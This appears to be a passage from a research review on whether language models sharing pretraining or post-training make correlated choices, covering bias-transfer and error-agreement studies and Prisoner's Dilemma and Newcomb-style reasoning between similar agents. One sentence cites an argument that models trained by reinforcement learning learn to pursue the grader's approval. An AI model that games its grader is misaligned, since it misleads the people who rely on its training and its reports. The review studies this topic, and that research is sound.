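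OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the effect may not come only from their pretraining data. But Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are the same size, and the same pattern appeared in versions of them that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tülu 2 or ShareGPT. The random seed also mattered, since some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

Neither instruction dataset was designed to change these biases, so the experiment supports only the limited claim that shared pretraining makes models somewhat more likely to agree on matters their developers did not target. The three copies of gpt-oss-120b show that shared pretraining may matter little when developers do target a choice.

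In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) used CKA to measure how similar the representations of 23 open models were, and had all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself, play four games. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar one. More similar pairs also did better in a game about contributing to a shared pot and in one about dividing a dollar.

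Models can do well together without making the same choices. In the shared-pot and dollar games, similarity still predicted better outcomes after Potter and colleagues accounted for how far apart the players' choices were. The models also saw each other's choices and reasoning after every round, so they could adapt. The two models with the lowest CKA similarity were the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, which presumably learned from much the same data, so CKA seems a poor guide to shared pretraining here.

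### Agreement between different companies' models

Models from different companies also often agree, including on wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results for 71 models from the Helm leaderboard and 349 from Hugging Face's leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%.

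Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared characteristic adds to this rate. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, since two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

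Accurate models may agree on errors partly because some of the questions they still get wrong have one especially tempting wrong option. Other questions may have a mistake in the answer key, so two models that give the right answer are counted as making the same error. Models with the same architecture also don't necessarily share pretraining, because different companies can train the same design on different data. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection between the models.

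Random guessing is too low a baseline when some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate how often other models choose the same wrong answer to a question. They count agreement among all cases in which at least one of the two models is wrong. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and two wrong answers match with probability h, the expected agreement under independence is

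E = h · p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

and the corrected agreement is

κ = (observed agreement − E) / (1 − E)

Suppose both models are wrong 40% of the time and h is 0.6. Then the expected agreement E is 0.15, and an observed agreement of 0.25 gives a κ of about 0.12. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than expected. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, Tieman and Markou found that κ averaged about 0.17 among the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 among the pairs with the least similar, so some agreement remains after the correction. But the formula seems to use each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model could still raise κ.

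*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 yes-or-no questions, and describes the models as a single oracle with noise. This conclusion is too strong, because errors can be correlated even when forecasts are not. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters pick probabilities unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86.

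Spiro suggests that models from different companies could agree because of overlapping pretraining data, similar architectures or similar reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the study can't separate these causes. Similar post-training is a plausible cause because companies want many of the same things from an assistant, such as clear answers and refusals of dangerous requests. Højmark and colleagues also argue that pursuing the grader's approval works in many training environments. If so, reinforcement learning at different companies could produce the same tendency in models with different pretraining.

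The instruction-data swap directly tests whether models that share pretraining make the same choices, but only on behavior the data didn't target. Models with the same instruction data and different bases were only slightly more alike than randomly grouped ones. The result could be very different for refusals, which developers train deliberately. Researchers could combine several base models with several post-training recipes and compare how the resulting assistants handle requests the recipes cover. Without such a test, agreement between two assistants from the same base can't be credited to pretraining alone.

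### The Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents

Dependence between choices matters most when each agent's payoff depends on what the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

A causal reasoner considers only what its choice can cause. Since its choice can't affect the other agent's, it treats the probability q that the other cooperates as fixed. Cooperating then gives 3q on average, while defecting gives 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, so the reasoner defects regardless of q.

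An evidential reasoner also treats its own choice as evidence about the other agent's. Suppose the other's act matches mine with probability m whichever I choose. My expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3m

defect: m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

Cooperating is better if 3m > 5 − 4m, or m > 5/7 (about 0.71). At m = 0.8, for example, cooperating gives 2.4 and defecting gives 1.8.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have long debated. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential reasoner expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. A causal reasoner takes both, because the prediction is already made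 and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Problems are called Newcomb-like when a choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar agent.

### Agreement without dependence

It is tempting to measure how often two assistants agree and use that number as m. But suppose assistants A and B each cooperate 95% of the time, independently of each other. They agree when both cooperate or both defect, which happens with probability

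0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

This is well above 5/7, yet A's choice is no evidence about B's. B cooperates with probability 0.95 whether A cooperates or defects, so no single m applies to both choices. Even an evidential reasoner in A's position would therefore defect.

Now suppose that shared pretraining has given both assistants the same tendency. Either both cooperate 95% of the time or both cooperate 5% of the time, and A considers these equally likely. The agreement rate is still 90.5%, but A's choice is now strong evidence about B's.

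| | Independent, 95% each | Shared but unknown tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| B cooperates, if A cooperates | 95% | 90.5% |
| B cooperates, if A defects | 95% | 9.5% |
| A's expected payoff from cooperating | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| A's expected payoff from defecting | 4.80 | 1.38 |

An evidential reasoner should defect when the choices are independent and cooperate when the assistants share a tendency, although the agreement rate is 0.905 in both cases. Agreement rates alone therefore can't show whether two assistants' choices depend on each other. Correcting for chance agreement, as Tieman and Markou do for wrong answers, distinguishes the two cases. With independent choices, the agreement expected by chance is also 0.905, so κ is zero. With the shared tendency, each assistant cooperates half the time overall, so the expected agreement is 0.5 and κ is 0.81.

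The dependence in this example comes from A's uncertainty about its own tendency to cooperate. If A already knew that both assistants cooperate 95% of the time, its choice would add no information about B. A researcher who has tested neither assistant also lacks this knowledge, so testing one would help predict the other. The swap experiment suggests that this holds to some degree for cognitive biases, which counts against the conclusion that shared pretraining creates no dependence.

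Differences in post-training would weaken the dependence. Suppose there is a probability r that post-training has given A and B opposite tendencies, one cooperating 95% of the time and the other 5%. Assistants with opposite tendencies agree only 9.5% of the time, so

m = 0.905(1 − r) + 0.095r

This falls below 5/7 once r exceeds about 0.24. An evidential reasoner therefore needs some confidence that post-training left the two tendencies aligned. Shared representations can't provide that confidence if they are compatible with either choice.

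Copies of the same model can also agree often while choosing independently. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and a group of people to name things such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. When matching earned a reward, two independent copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. If a model gave one answer 85% of the time and spread the rest over many others, two copies choosing independently would match about 72% of the time, since 0.85² is about 0.72.

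When the reward was for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Different models matched less often than copies did, but the same contrasts with people remained. Telling a model that it was facing an identical copy changed its written reasoning considerably but had little effect on the results on average. So even identical weights don't guarantee the same choice, and telling a model that another agent is a copy doesn't necessarily help it coordinate with that agent.

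### What models do when told they are similar

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models that another agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, then had them play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0.

Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. It reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other agent did, so two identical reasoners would both defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at 80% similarity but never at higher similarity. GPT-4o, an older model, chose fairly randomly throughout. The other eight models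 were all recent, so recent training alone evidently doesn't determine which kind of reasoning a model uses.

The models interpreted the similarity percentage in different ways. Kundu and colleagues define it as b, the probability that if one agent changes its strategy, the other makes the same change. Otherwise, the other keeps its original strategy. Starting from mutual defection, switching to cooperation has an expected payoff of 2b and continuing to defect has a payoff of 1, so switching is better if b exceeds 1/2. If the percentage instead meant m, the probability that the other agent matches either choice, the threshold for these payoffs would be 3/4. Gemini and Qwen used a threshold of 1/2 in some of their written reasoning, while Claude Haiku used the matching interpretation in one run at 80%, comparing expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

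They also measured how similar five of the models really were by comparing their answers on four benchmarks. One benchmark consisted of Newcomb-like questions, including whether exact copies should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The similarity scores were between 62% and 99%, except for answer matches on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. Random answers to the Newcomb-like questions would match 34.1% of the time.

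Some of the Newcomb-like questions have a correct answer, so two models can match on them just by getting them right. A high match rate also doesn't mean two models will act alike. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini were among these five, yet when told the other agent was 100% similar, Gemini always cooperated and GPT-5.4 mini always defected.

The Newcomb-like questions come from a dataset that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. According to Kundu and colleagues, Oesterheld's team found that more capable models are more favorable to evidential reasoning, and Anthropic reported the same trend in 2026. A trend across models of different capability can't show whether the preference comes from pretraining or post-training. Researchers would need to compare each base model with its post-trained versions, ideally several per base, and see whether they favor the same kind of reasoning.

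When the models played each other using their measured similarity, their average payoff depended heavily on the benchmark used to measure it. The payoff was 1.73 with moral dilemmas, 1.43 with Newcomb-like questions and 1.02 with Humanity's Last Exam, where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. Yet whether the benchmark was relevant mostly didn't affect the models' choices. Gemini and Claude cooperated more at high similarity even when the prompt said the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either agent's behavior. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated those scores as noise, but they sometimes cooperated when the coin tosses matched 100% of the time.
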